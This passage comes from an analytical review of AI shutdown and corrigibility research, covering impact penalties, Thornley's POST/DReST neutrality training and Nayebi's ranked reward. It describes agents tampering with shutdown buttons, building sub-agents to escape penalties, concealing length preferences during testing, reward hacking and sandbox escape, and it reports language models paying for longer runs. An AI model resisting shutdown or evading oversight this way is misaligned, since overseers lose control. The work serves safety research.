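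*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test suite by Wainwright and Eckersley, is much harder. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and has billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) trained agents in SafeLife to build or remove certain patterns and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignores. The paper used one auxiliary goal, the output of a small network trained on 100,000 frames of random exploration.

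| Task | Side effects compared with the same algorithm without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state was better at limiting side effects in the second and fourth tasks. In the third task, where the world changes by itself, the agent usually wandered under this penalty without earning any reward.

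These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. But Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels, and the penalty reduced side effects without eliminating them. It also doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

### Harm that the penalty misses

Nobody has proved that a penalty based on random auxiliary goals will cover the harms people care about. In the robot example, shredding a customer's parcel affects neither the running goal nor the charging goal, so its penalty is zero. Adding more goals does not always help. Five were enough to protect the crate in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight did worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

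They do prove something about reversible actions. If the agent can get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 the two states differ in value by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.996 and k = 5, that is about 5 out of a possible 250. The theorem shows that the penalty for easily reversible actions is small, but it doesn't rule out a small penalty for irreversible ones.

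Doing nothing can be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a baseline of this kind is hard to define for every task at once.

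The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back, because it penalises each change only once. It also removes the incentive to repair accidental damage, because that damage is already part of the baseline and the repair may itself count as a change.

A robot can also gain a lot of control through small steps that add up, with little penalty. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step once the robot controls every machine in the warehouse, which would take it 20 steps of work. With γ = 0.996, the value of having control now is 250, and the value of having it in 20 steps is about 231. Under the penalty, the robot therefore already has 92% of this ability, and taking control adds only about 8% of the scale. At λ = 0.67, this gives a penalty of about 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing a task in the gridworlds. A discount factor of 0.9 would make the measured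 change much larger, but Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors heavily penalise ordinary movement.

Choosing the strength of the penalty is also difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty so strong that the system does nothing, then weakening it until the system does something useful. They warn that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist, so a small reduction could take the system straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. Turner, posting as TurnTrout on the AI Alignment Forum, claims that four numbers are enough to set the strength so that the agent picks a reasonable, non-catastrophic plan on the first try. This claim assumes that the impact measure rates catastrophes as high impact.

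### The sub-agent loophole

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, February 2020) describes a more general way around the penalty. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can avoid it by building another agent to act in its place.

Suppose the warehouse robot builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two steps, then do whatever serves the first robot's task. During those two steps the second robot can't help or hinder the first in pursuing its auxiliary goals, so building and starting it needn't incur a penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, which is also the baseline action, so its penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

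Rollouts don't always close the loophole. If they are computed with the first robot following some policy other than doing nothing, it can program the second robot to preserve the first's auxiliary values only while the first follows that policy. The first robot then actually does nothing, which leaves the second free to act.

One repair is to assume inaction in both the baseline and the rollouts. The second robot can then no longer tell the imagined world from the real one, and some limits return, though they are weaker than the original ones. The first robot had to avoid gaining the ability to do certain things, whereas the second only has to avoid doing them. It can stand right next to a forbidden button as long as its program prevents it from pressing the button.

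An agent can use sub-agents to avoid only the part of the penalty that limits gains in ability. If it gives its legs to a helper it can't command, it is still penalised for what it can no longer do, so Armstrong considers relative reachability less damaged by sub-agents than AUP. Unfortunately, the penalty on gains is also the part that deterred the agent from disabling its off switch.

A natural response is to count a sub-agent's abilities as the agent's own, but this requires a definition of "sub-agent". *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* warns that the agent could get around an imperfect definition by building something just outside it. Armstrong compares a helper following its program to a boulder rolling under the laws of physics. It is hard to say what either "could" have done instead. The agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper. For example, a robot that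 disables its own steering can roll past a button without gaining the ability to turn towards it.

In the comments, one reader suggested that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish sub-agents from people, and that robust measures will need to include details of the particular environment. Turner replied that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that working out who is responsible for an effect is a distraction. The SafeLife results support his claim about scaling, but they are little evidence about the loophole because the agents had no realistic way to build another agent.

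### What a theorem could promise in an open world

The AUP formula does give one simple guarantee when task rewards are never negative and their discounted total is at most B. Doing nothing forever has no penalty, so it is worth at least 0. An optimal policy must be worth at least as much, so its total discounted penalty, after scaling, can't exceed B/λ.

This bound holds for any auxiliary goals and in any world the model can describe. It also holds for the robot that shreds parcels and the one that builds a helper, since both have a penalty of zero. Turning the bound into a guarantee about the world would require a proof that every serious harm changes the measure. That proof would need a description of serious harm, which low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) call the formalisation of low impact elusive.

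Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, prove a different kind of result. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller AI models or simple safety checks, that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a human. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the strength of the penalty:

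λ_new = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless steps make it slightly less so. If enough caution reliably prevents harm, the long-run average loss is at most α. This holds no matter how likely different situations are, even if an adversary picks them.

Adding up the adjustments over T steps shows that the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. If losses stay at or below α whenever λ is above some safe level, λ can't rise much past that level, so the second term shrinks as T grows. With a target α of 5%, a step size η of 0.1, a starting λ of 0 and a safe level of 10, the average loss is at most about 15% after 1,000 steps and 6% after 10,000.

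Overman and Bayati tested the method on software repairs, where weaker overseers constrained a deliberately misaligned stronger agent, and on text games that track ethical violations. Violation rates came close to the targets in both.

This guarantee holds for a system in an open world, but only on average. A 5% target allows 500 harmful steps in 10,000, and one of them could disable the off switch. Someone also has to notice each loss, and the baseline action has to be safe. A harmful action gets zero penalty at any λ if every overseer gives it the same scores as the baseline.

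### The five claims for low impact

For AUP, the specification is the weakest of the five claims. People want an agent that does little damage, but AUP specifies an agent whose own abilities change little, and the sub-agent loophole arises from this difference.

The model has to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the planning agents that passed the off-switch test had a perfect model. AUP also assumes that the agent can see the state. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* addresses this limit with a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs.

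The mathematics is sound but limited. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues shows that Q-learning with the AUP reward converges, but not that the resulting behaviour is safe. The gridworld agents show that the conditions can be met together while an agent still does useful work.

For a deployed system, the auxiliary values come from trained networks, so errors in those values carry over into the penalty. Many systems also lack an obvious way to do nothing. For example, an AI agent halfway through moving a company's database may do more harm by stopping than by finishing.

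New tools can weaken the penalty without any change to λ. If a tool doubles everything the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals, the scale also doubles, and the penalty for breaking the same machine may halve.

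## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Attainable utility preservation and utility indifference both add a term to what the agent maximises. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks instead which preferences would make an agent leave its shutdown button alone. He starts by proving that any preference about being shut down can cause trouble.

### Why a preference leads to tampering

In the setting of Thornley's First Theorem, the agent's action changes only the chance that someone presses the button. Say the chance is 10% if the agent leaves the button alone, 1% if it tries to prevent a press and 50% if it tries to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent looks a step ahead and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It also makes four further assumptions about the agent:

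- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

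Because the agent looks a step ahead, it treats the three actions as gambles with a 90%, 99% and 50% chance of staying on. If it prefers staying on, the last condition makes it choose the 99% gamble, so it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers being off, it chooses the 50% gamble and tries to cause the press. Even a slight preference is enough, because the agent gives up nothing by tampering in this setting.

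Thornley looks for a condition that designers could safely build an agent to violate. An agent that never looked ahead would be useless, and one that ignored better odds would hardly act sensibly. Designers could train the agent to dislike tampering, but he doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough.

The remaining possibility is an agent with no preference between being on and being off. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them, it can lack a preference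 in at most 6 of those pairs, so it has a reason to tamper in at least 30.

### Gaps and ties

The limit of 6 comes from how indifference works. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 5, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run, because the extra fact breaks the tie.

Incomplete preferences are less sensitive to small improvements than indifference is. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music usually still can't if the musician's salary rises by £100. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent can have a preferential gap between every short run and every long run, however many facts each contains, and still prefer more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length.

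Thornley proposes to train agents with this pattern, which he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions until shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When outcomes are certain, a POST agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in a run of that length.

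Under POST, the First Theorem no longer predicts tampering. Every run in which someone presses the button is shorter than every run in which nobody does, so the agent has no preference between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly divides each act into a shutdown instruction and everything else, and requires preferences over each part to be independent of preferences over the other.

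### From certain outcomes to gambles

POST covers outcomes that are certain, but most real actions only change probabilities. Neutrality is the property meant to keep the agent safe. Suppose two gambles, X and Y, have exactly the same possible run lengths. A neutral agent always chooses X if it prefers X to Y for at least one length and ranks X at least as high for all the others. It therefore never accepts a worse result at every length to make a longer run more likely.

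Suppose the warehouse robot's pallet only lowers the chance of a press from 10% to 1% per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, blocking the button is worth about 8.3 and leaving it alone about 5.3, so a robot that maximises expected utility blocks it. A neutral robot compares its options separately for each possible run length. In a run of five steps, it sorts five parcels if it leaves the button alone and four if it first pushes the pallet. Pushing the pallet also loses one parcel in runs of any other length, so the neutral robot leaves the button alone whatever its discount factor.

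*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Thornley that POST implies Neutrality if the agent also meets some other conditions. The paper considers it plausible that competent agents meet those conditions.

The last condition of the First Theorem supplies part of the argument. If the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, it has no preference between leaving the button alone and tampering for free. It prefers free tampering to costly tampering. If the first two options were tied, the agent would therefore prefer leaving the button alone to costly tampering. This doesn't follow if there is a gap between them, because making one option slightly worse need not create a preference. POST relies on such gaps to avoid the Second Theorem, so this easy proof of Neutrality is unavailable.

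So the proof also needs the principle that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give up anything it values to shift probability from one to the other. That seems reasonable, since the agent would get nothing it wants in return. But this is a separate claim about the agent, and training has to make it true too.

The first version of Cullen and colleagues' paper uses a stronger condition, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

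Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the utility of X given a run of length l, and the sum covers every length with nonzero probability. The probabilities don't appear in the sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, present a training method for POST called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent collects coins in the same small world over many rounds and can't remember its earlier choices. In round i its reward is

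λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. The other factor discourages choosing the same length repeatedly. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row gets a reward of 0.81 times c/m for choosing it again and 1.23 times c/m for choosing a short run.

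A two-round example shows why the agent does best by choosing at random. Suppose it always collects all the coins it can and chooses the long run with probability p. It earns 1 in the first round, then about 1.05 in the second if it switches length or 0.95 if it repeats the same length. An agent that remembered its first choice would switch, but this agent has no memory, so it switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2.

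Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one round, any policy that maximises expected DReST reward also gets the highest possible score on two measures:

Neutrality score = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness score = Σ P(l) · E[C | l] / max E[C | l]

P(l) is the probability that the policy produces a run of length l, and C is the value of the coins collected. The maximum is over all policies. The neutrality score measures how random the choice of length is, and ranges from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. It is a test of POST, but an agent can score well without satisfying the Neutrality condition for gambles. In the 2025 paper, simple table-based agents trained in a single gridworld learned to be both neutral and useful by these measures.

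### Full marks with fewer coins

An agent can get a perfect usefulness score without collecting many coins. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a gridworld where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. Suppose two steps are enough to reach a coin worth 2, and five are enough to also collect one worth 4.

| Policy | Neutrality score | Usefulness score | Average value of coins |
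|---|---|---|---|
| Always extend the run and take both coins | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Never extend it, and take the first coin | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Extend it half the time, and take every coin within reach | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Extend it half the time, but take only the first coin | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |

If the second coin were worth 1,000, the best neutral policy would average 502, while always extending would average 1,002. Thorstad points out that the loss from neutrality can grow without limit. With two possible lengths, the loss stays below half of the total available. With ten lengths, of which only the longest pays well, it approaches 90%.

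He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, the agent does its best for each possible length of its run but ignores its own influence on that length.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins collected is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They don't use that measure because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to do well on it, and such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense. Outside a gridworld, many things affect how long an agent runs, and a neutral agent takes the odds of each run length as given and works as well as it can. In jobs where people decide how long the agent runs, neutrality may reduce usefulness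 only a little.

Neutrality reduces performance more when the agent has to work to keep running. Suppose the warehouse robot can give up a step of sorting to lower the chance that its battery runs flat. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't recharge unless its designers make recharging part of the task. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents for Neutrality and measure their overall performance, which would show how large the loss is in practice.

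### Language models that can pay for a longer run

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train small neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 with new layouts. With two standard training algorithms, the agents had neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 and a usefulness score of 0.74. Agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins had neutrality scores of 0 and usefulness scores of 0.67 and 0.64. These ordinary agents had done better than the DReST agents on the training worlds, so the randomness of DReST may have prevented overfitting. The ordinary agents may have collected more coins in the tests, since the usefulness score doesn't measure an agent's choice of how long to run.

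The 7 October 2026 revision of *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced the paper's results for language models because the order of the options had partly driven the earlier ones. It covers four open models with 8 to 20 billion weights. Each training prompt describes a task and asks the model to choose when to be shut down and how well to do the work. For example, the model can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3 after 50,000 time steps, or one that scores 9 or 7 after 100,000.

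On 500 prompts with new kinds of task, the DReST models had neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. These scores are estimated from eight answers per prompt, so a model that chose between the two lengths with equal probability would score about 0.90 on average. Usefulness was at least 0.99.

Another test checked Neutrality itself. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lowers both scores by 2. The expected score rises from 5.10 to 5.50, so a model that maximises it writes the script. A neutral model declines because the script lowers the score whether shutdown is early or late. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores for a better chance of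 a late shutdown. In the low-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6.

| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary fine-tuning | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

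DReST lowered every rate, but Neutrality requires a rate of zero. The most informative result is for gpt-oss-20b, which paid for a longer run in three-quarters of its answers even though its neutrality score of 0.88 was close to the ceiling. Either its lack of preference doesn't carry over to the new prompts, or it violates one of the further conditions in Thornley's proof. Either way, training for POST has not been enough to produce Neutrality.

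Random answers don't seem to explain the improvement. The DReST models changed the shutdown time in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the score for at least one length and lowered it for neither. They changed it in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so lowered the expected score and the score at each length. Two of the models also fell below 50% on the low-gain test, which random guessing alone would not produce.

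### What random choice shows about a capable agent

A gridworld agent that presses the delay button half the time has, by definition, no preference about how long it runs in that gridworld, but the definition doesn't cover its choices anywhere else.

Capable agents with different goals could all choose at random during training. One might have no preference about length. Another might want a high total DReST reward and choose at random to get it. That agent's behaviour outside training is hard to predict, because there is no series of rounds to maximise over. A third might prefer to run for as long as possible but hide this whenever it judges that someone is testing it. The small gridworld agents can't scheme like this, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents that can. The language models could describe such a scheme, but they only picked options from a list, and their answers didn't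 affect how long they ran.

Cullen and colleagues call their results early evidence and plan tests in more realistic environments. They also report that Thornley expects POST to be easier to teach than human values, for two reasons. Trainers can see exactly how long a run lasted, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, and the condition is simple enough that it may generalise well. Accurate scoring is an advantage over a reward for "not manipulating people", which nobody can score reliably. Cullen and colleagues have yet to compare how well POST and the alternatives generalise.

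### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad also questions whether the First Theorem shows that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most, where continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop.

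Thorstad extends Thornley's model with an earlier step in which a human can request shutdown. The request can change the agent's beliefs, as in the off-switch game. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and stopping at 4. After an urgent request, it thinks there is a 10% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −200. Carrying on is now worth −11, so the agent prefers to stop. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to make the shutdown button more likely to be pressed.

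An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes also violates the condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering. It won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything else turns out the same.

Both replies assume an agent that cares somewhat about people. Thorstad says that those who use the theorem to argue for existential risk must defend the assumption that agents will care so little about people that even an emphatic warning won't move them. Thornley's argument that full alignment is difficult doesn't establish this, because an agent can fall short of full alignment and still heed a warning.

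That is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument about risk, but it matters less to the search for a guarantee, because POST is meant as a failsafe for agents whose other preferences have gone wrong. An agent that cares only about parcels can infer from a request to stop that a press is likely, but not that sorting has become less valuable. Thorstad and Thornley disagree about how badly training can go wrong, and neither the theorem nor Thorstad's extension of it can settle that.

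### Agents that want to be shut down

The opposite approach is to give the agent the goal of being shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version from 2016, in which the agent gets negative rewards everywhere except in its shutdown state. It shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed making useful work the agent's means of getting shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between the system and the outside world. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system escape it and reach an off switch. The outer one is as strong as possible. A system that can't escape the inner sandbox does its assigned work as a second-best goal.

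This design deliberately drops the 2015 requirement that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. Conitzer warns that the system might shut itself down destructively, or first build other AI systems to keep it off. It might also delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make its plan more reliable. Developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until it no longer catches dangerous abilities. Even a system that works as planned could cause problems if it finds a way to shut down after people have come to depend on it.

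### The five claims for neutral agents

Neutrality doesn't fully specify shutdown compliance, because it forbids an agent from giving up task value to run longer but not from tampering in ways that help the task. If cutting the conveyor cable raises the task value by 0.1 at every run length, a neutral robot cuts it. When tampering sacrifices no task value, Neutrality neither requires nor forbids it. Neutrality also permits an agent to build sub-agents that resist shutdown if they help with the task at every run length, as a reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges. The reply adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up task value to hide what it was building.

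The model of the world matters because Neutrality compares only gambles with the same possible run lengths. It doesn't cover placing a pallet where it makes pressing the shutdown button impossible, since the robot then runs forever. Hardly anything is impossible in an open world, but the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so Neutrality could fail to apply if the agent rounds a tiny chance of shutdown down to zero.

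The theorem about DReST is not vacuous, because in the two-coin gridworld a policy that tosses a fair coin and then collects everything within reach meets both of its measures exactly. However, the theorem covers only policies that maximise the reward, and the trained gridworld agents fall well short of that. Language models fail to reach Neutrality, so for them the argument from POST to shutdown compliance fails before deployment.

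Later changes could also undo the training. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a language model's answers. At a temperature of zero, the same weights give essentially the same answer every time, which counts as a preference under the behavioural definition. Ordinary fine-tuning is probably another threat, since it reduced the original Qwen3-14B model's neutrality score from 0.23 to 0.03 and might do the same to a model that has already learned to choose at random.

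## A reward in five ranked parts that is claimed to be provably corrigible

A neutral agent may still lie, break things, or cut the cable to its own shutdown button if that helps with the task. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to rule out all of these by giving each safety property its own part of the reward, weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Nayebi's paper first appeared in July 2025, and a revised version came out in February 2026 in the proceedings of a machine-ethics workshop. In the revised abstract, Nayebi calls the design "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

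### The five parts and their weights

The setting is the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, with one addition: the assistant can send the human a message. As before, it can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. Its reward has five parts:

- Deference (U₁) is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
- Switch access (U₂) is 0 if the assistant leaves the chance that the off switch works as it was. Otherwise it is minus the size of the change.
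- Truthfulness (U₃) is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 if anything is false.
- Low impact (U₄) lies between −1 and 0. It adapts the side-effect penalty of attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot see the state, by comparing what the agent expects after its move with what it would expect after doing nothing.
- Task (U₅) is the ordinary reward, somewhere between −B and B.

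The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅ and must meet three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest side effect that the impact measure can register, and it is at most 1. Suppose the warehouse robot's task reward runs from −10 to 10, and its impact measure registers either no side effect or a complete one, so that c = 1. The weights 80, 60, 40, 30 and 1 then meet all three conditions. (These weights, and the calculations below that use them, are not in Nayebi's paper.)

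| What the robot does | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly, and the human stops it | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Asks honestly, gets approval, and causes a side effect | 80 | 0 | 40 | −30 | 10 | 100 |
| Lies to get approval | 80 | 0 | −40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Acts without asking | −80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| Disables the switch and acts | −80 | −60 | 40 | 0 | 10 | −90 |

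Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no measured side effects, and within those limits does the task as well as it can. The proof, in the appendix to Nayebi's July 2025 version, works by swapping. Take any policy that sometimes acts without asking or switches itself off, and replace those moves with waiting. Deference rises by 2α₁. At worst, the swap turns a true statement into a lie, a harmless outcome into a harmful one, and the best task result into the worst. The net gain is therefore at least

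Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

With the example weights this is 30. The first condition on the weights requires it to be positive, so the original policy was not optimal. The same argument rules out lies, with a margin of Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (also 30), and side effects, with a margin of Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ (10).

### How much of this is already in the reward

The robot receives reward for waiting, and the theorem's conclusion is that it waits. Much of the rest also follows from how the game is set up. When the human says "off", the robot is switched off automatically under the rules of the game, so it never has to decide whether to comply. The proof that it leaves the switch alone has one step, which is to assume that waiting never disables the switch. That assumption is why α₂ appears in none of the three conditions.

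The theorem does add a condition on how large each weight must be for a plain sum to behave like a strict ranking. Nayebi emphasises in slides for the workshop that the result also holds whatever the human does. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, this one defers however often the human errs. It also keeps waiting in the cases where Garber and colleagues' assistants asked less often because the humans were better informed.

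That reliability comes from taking the decision away from the robot, so the driverless car would now wait for the toddler's approval. A designer who can detect when the robot acts without asking, well enough to penalise it, could perhaps block such actions outright. The reward is more useful where nobody can block them, for instance when training is the only way to shape a network's behaviour.

The switch part improves on utility indifference. An indifferent robot would disable its own button for a gain of 0.1, whereas here it would lose 60 by doing so. But the switch part only measures whether the robot itself would end up off. If the robot still stops and only the conveyor keeps running, the switch part stays at 0, and the harm has to show up in one of the auxiliary measures in the impact part.

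The impact part can make the robot reluctant to do useful work. The third condition makes even the smallest measurable side effect outweigh the largest possible difference in task reward. In the table, the robot does better when the human stops it than when the human approves a job with a side effect, so it has a reason to word its request so that the human is more likely to refuse. The proof also assumes that some truthful message always brings the penalty to exactly zero, which may not hold for a robot whose job is to move things. Nayebi suggests ignoring penalties below a threshold, which would leave small side effects unpenalized.

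Nayebi motivates the separate parts with an impossibility result. No agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every world where, among other things, some action permanently replaces the agent's reward with a much higher one. The weighted sum of the parts is itself a single stream of reward, so an agent maximising it would have the same reason to replace its reward, although Nayebi argues that the weight gaps avoid this problem. The later theorems avoid it because their game scores every history by the original five parts, so no action can replace the reward.

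Keeping the parts separate still has a practical advantage. Common training methods for language models merge obedience, honesty and helpfulness into one learned score, with no guarantee of which takes priority when they conflict. With separate parts, a developer can at least test each one and see its weight.

### Learned parts

Nobody has exact formulas for truthfulness or impact in the real world, so Theorem 2 allows the assistant to learn its reward and to plan imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest difference, over all possible histories, between the learned reward and the true one. Let ε_ctrl be how far the assistant's expected true reward falls short of the best possible. The probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a measured side effect is then at most

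(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

With the example weights, the fractions sum to 1/6, so the combined error must be below 0.06 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. Even with perfect planning, the learned reward can be off by at most 0.015 in any history. Since deference has a weight of 80, an error in that part alone must stay below 0.0002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Doubling all the weights doesn't help, because it also doubles the effect of each error.

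An assistant that passes this test is not necessarily beneficial. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The assistant asks, gets approval and does harm. If the overseer stops the assistant whenever she should, and stopping is harmless on average, then by Carey and Everitt's result on shutdown instructability, a perfectly optimal assistant is worth at least 0 to her. If the assistant is not perfectly optimal, its expected value is at least −B times the bound on the probability of failure.

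### Average error and worst-case error

The abstract describes parts learned "to mean-squared error ε", the average of the squared errors across samples, which is what developers usually measure. Theorem 2 instead requires a limit on the worst error in any history, which a small average doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the robot's learned deference part is right in all but one of a million equally likely histories. In that one, it gives +1 instead of −1 for acting without asking. The mean-squared error is 4 divided by a million, or 0.000004, which would look very good in any evaluation. But the worst-case error in the total reward is 2 × 80 = 160. With that error, Theorem 2 guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 107, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

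The one bad history matters because the robot picks its actions by their scores. In the flawed situation, acting without asking appears to be worth 130. If the human approves half of such requests, asking is worth 125, so the robot acts. If each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw like this, a tester who samples 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding a flawed one, while a robot that compares three million has about a 95% chance of encountering one. The robot will tend to choose the flawed plan because the flaw raises its score.

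A small average error does limit the worst error if every history is sampled often enough. If each history has a probability of at least q, the worst error is at most the square root of the mean-squared error divided by q. If q is one in a million, keeping the worst error below 0.015 requires a mean-squared error below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the robot with the small greyscale camera, the average probability of an image is one over a number with about 24,000 digits, so the bound is useless.

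Nayebi's workshop slides point to the same difficulty. They cite a companion paper's finding that reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in its reward, is inevitable for agents with limited computing power in large state spaces. The slides recommend concentrating on the important parts of the state space. That may well be good engineering advice, but Theorem 2 assumes a limit on errors over all histories, not just the important ones.

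The definition of ε_ctrl also relies on an unstated assumption, since it compares the assistant with the best policy under the true reward, which nobody can compute if the reward had to be learned. A developer can at best check how well the assistant does under the learned reward. Defining ε_ctrl by the shortfall under the learned reward easily fixes this, because the two shortfalls differ by at most 2ε_model, and it reduces the 4 in the bound to a 2. The bound still depends on the worst-case error.

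### Many rounds and sub-agents

In Theorem 3, the game repeats for T rounds, with later rewards discounted by γ. In each round the assistant proposes an action and the human either approves it or switches the assistant off for good. She cannot refuse one action and keep the assistant running.

The assistant can also start sub-agents, and Nayebi defines the action that starts one so that the new agent inherits all five parts and their weights. The theorem therefore assumes the 2015 requirement about sub-agents rather than deriving it. The model doesn't cover a robot that assembles a second sorter from spare parts without using this action.

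For such an assistant, the theorem states that the probability of failure in any round is bounded, that people are unlikely to lose control gradually, and that the human is better off than if she had switched the assistant off at the start. Each claim depends on conditions that are worth checking with numbers.

### A guarantee for very impatient agents

Swapping one action can change everything that happens afterwards. To make sure that the gain in the current round outweighs any later loss, Theorem 3 requires each of the margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ to exceed

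2B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

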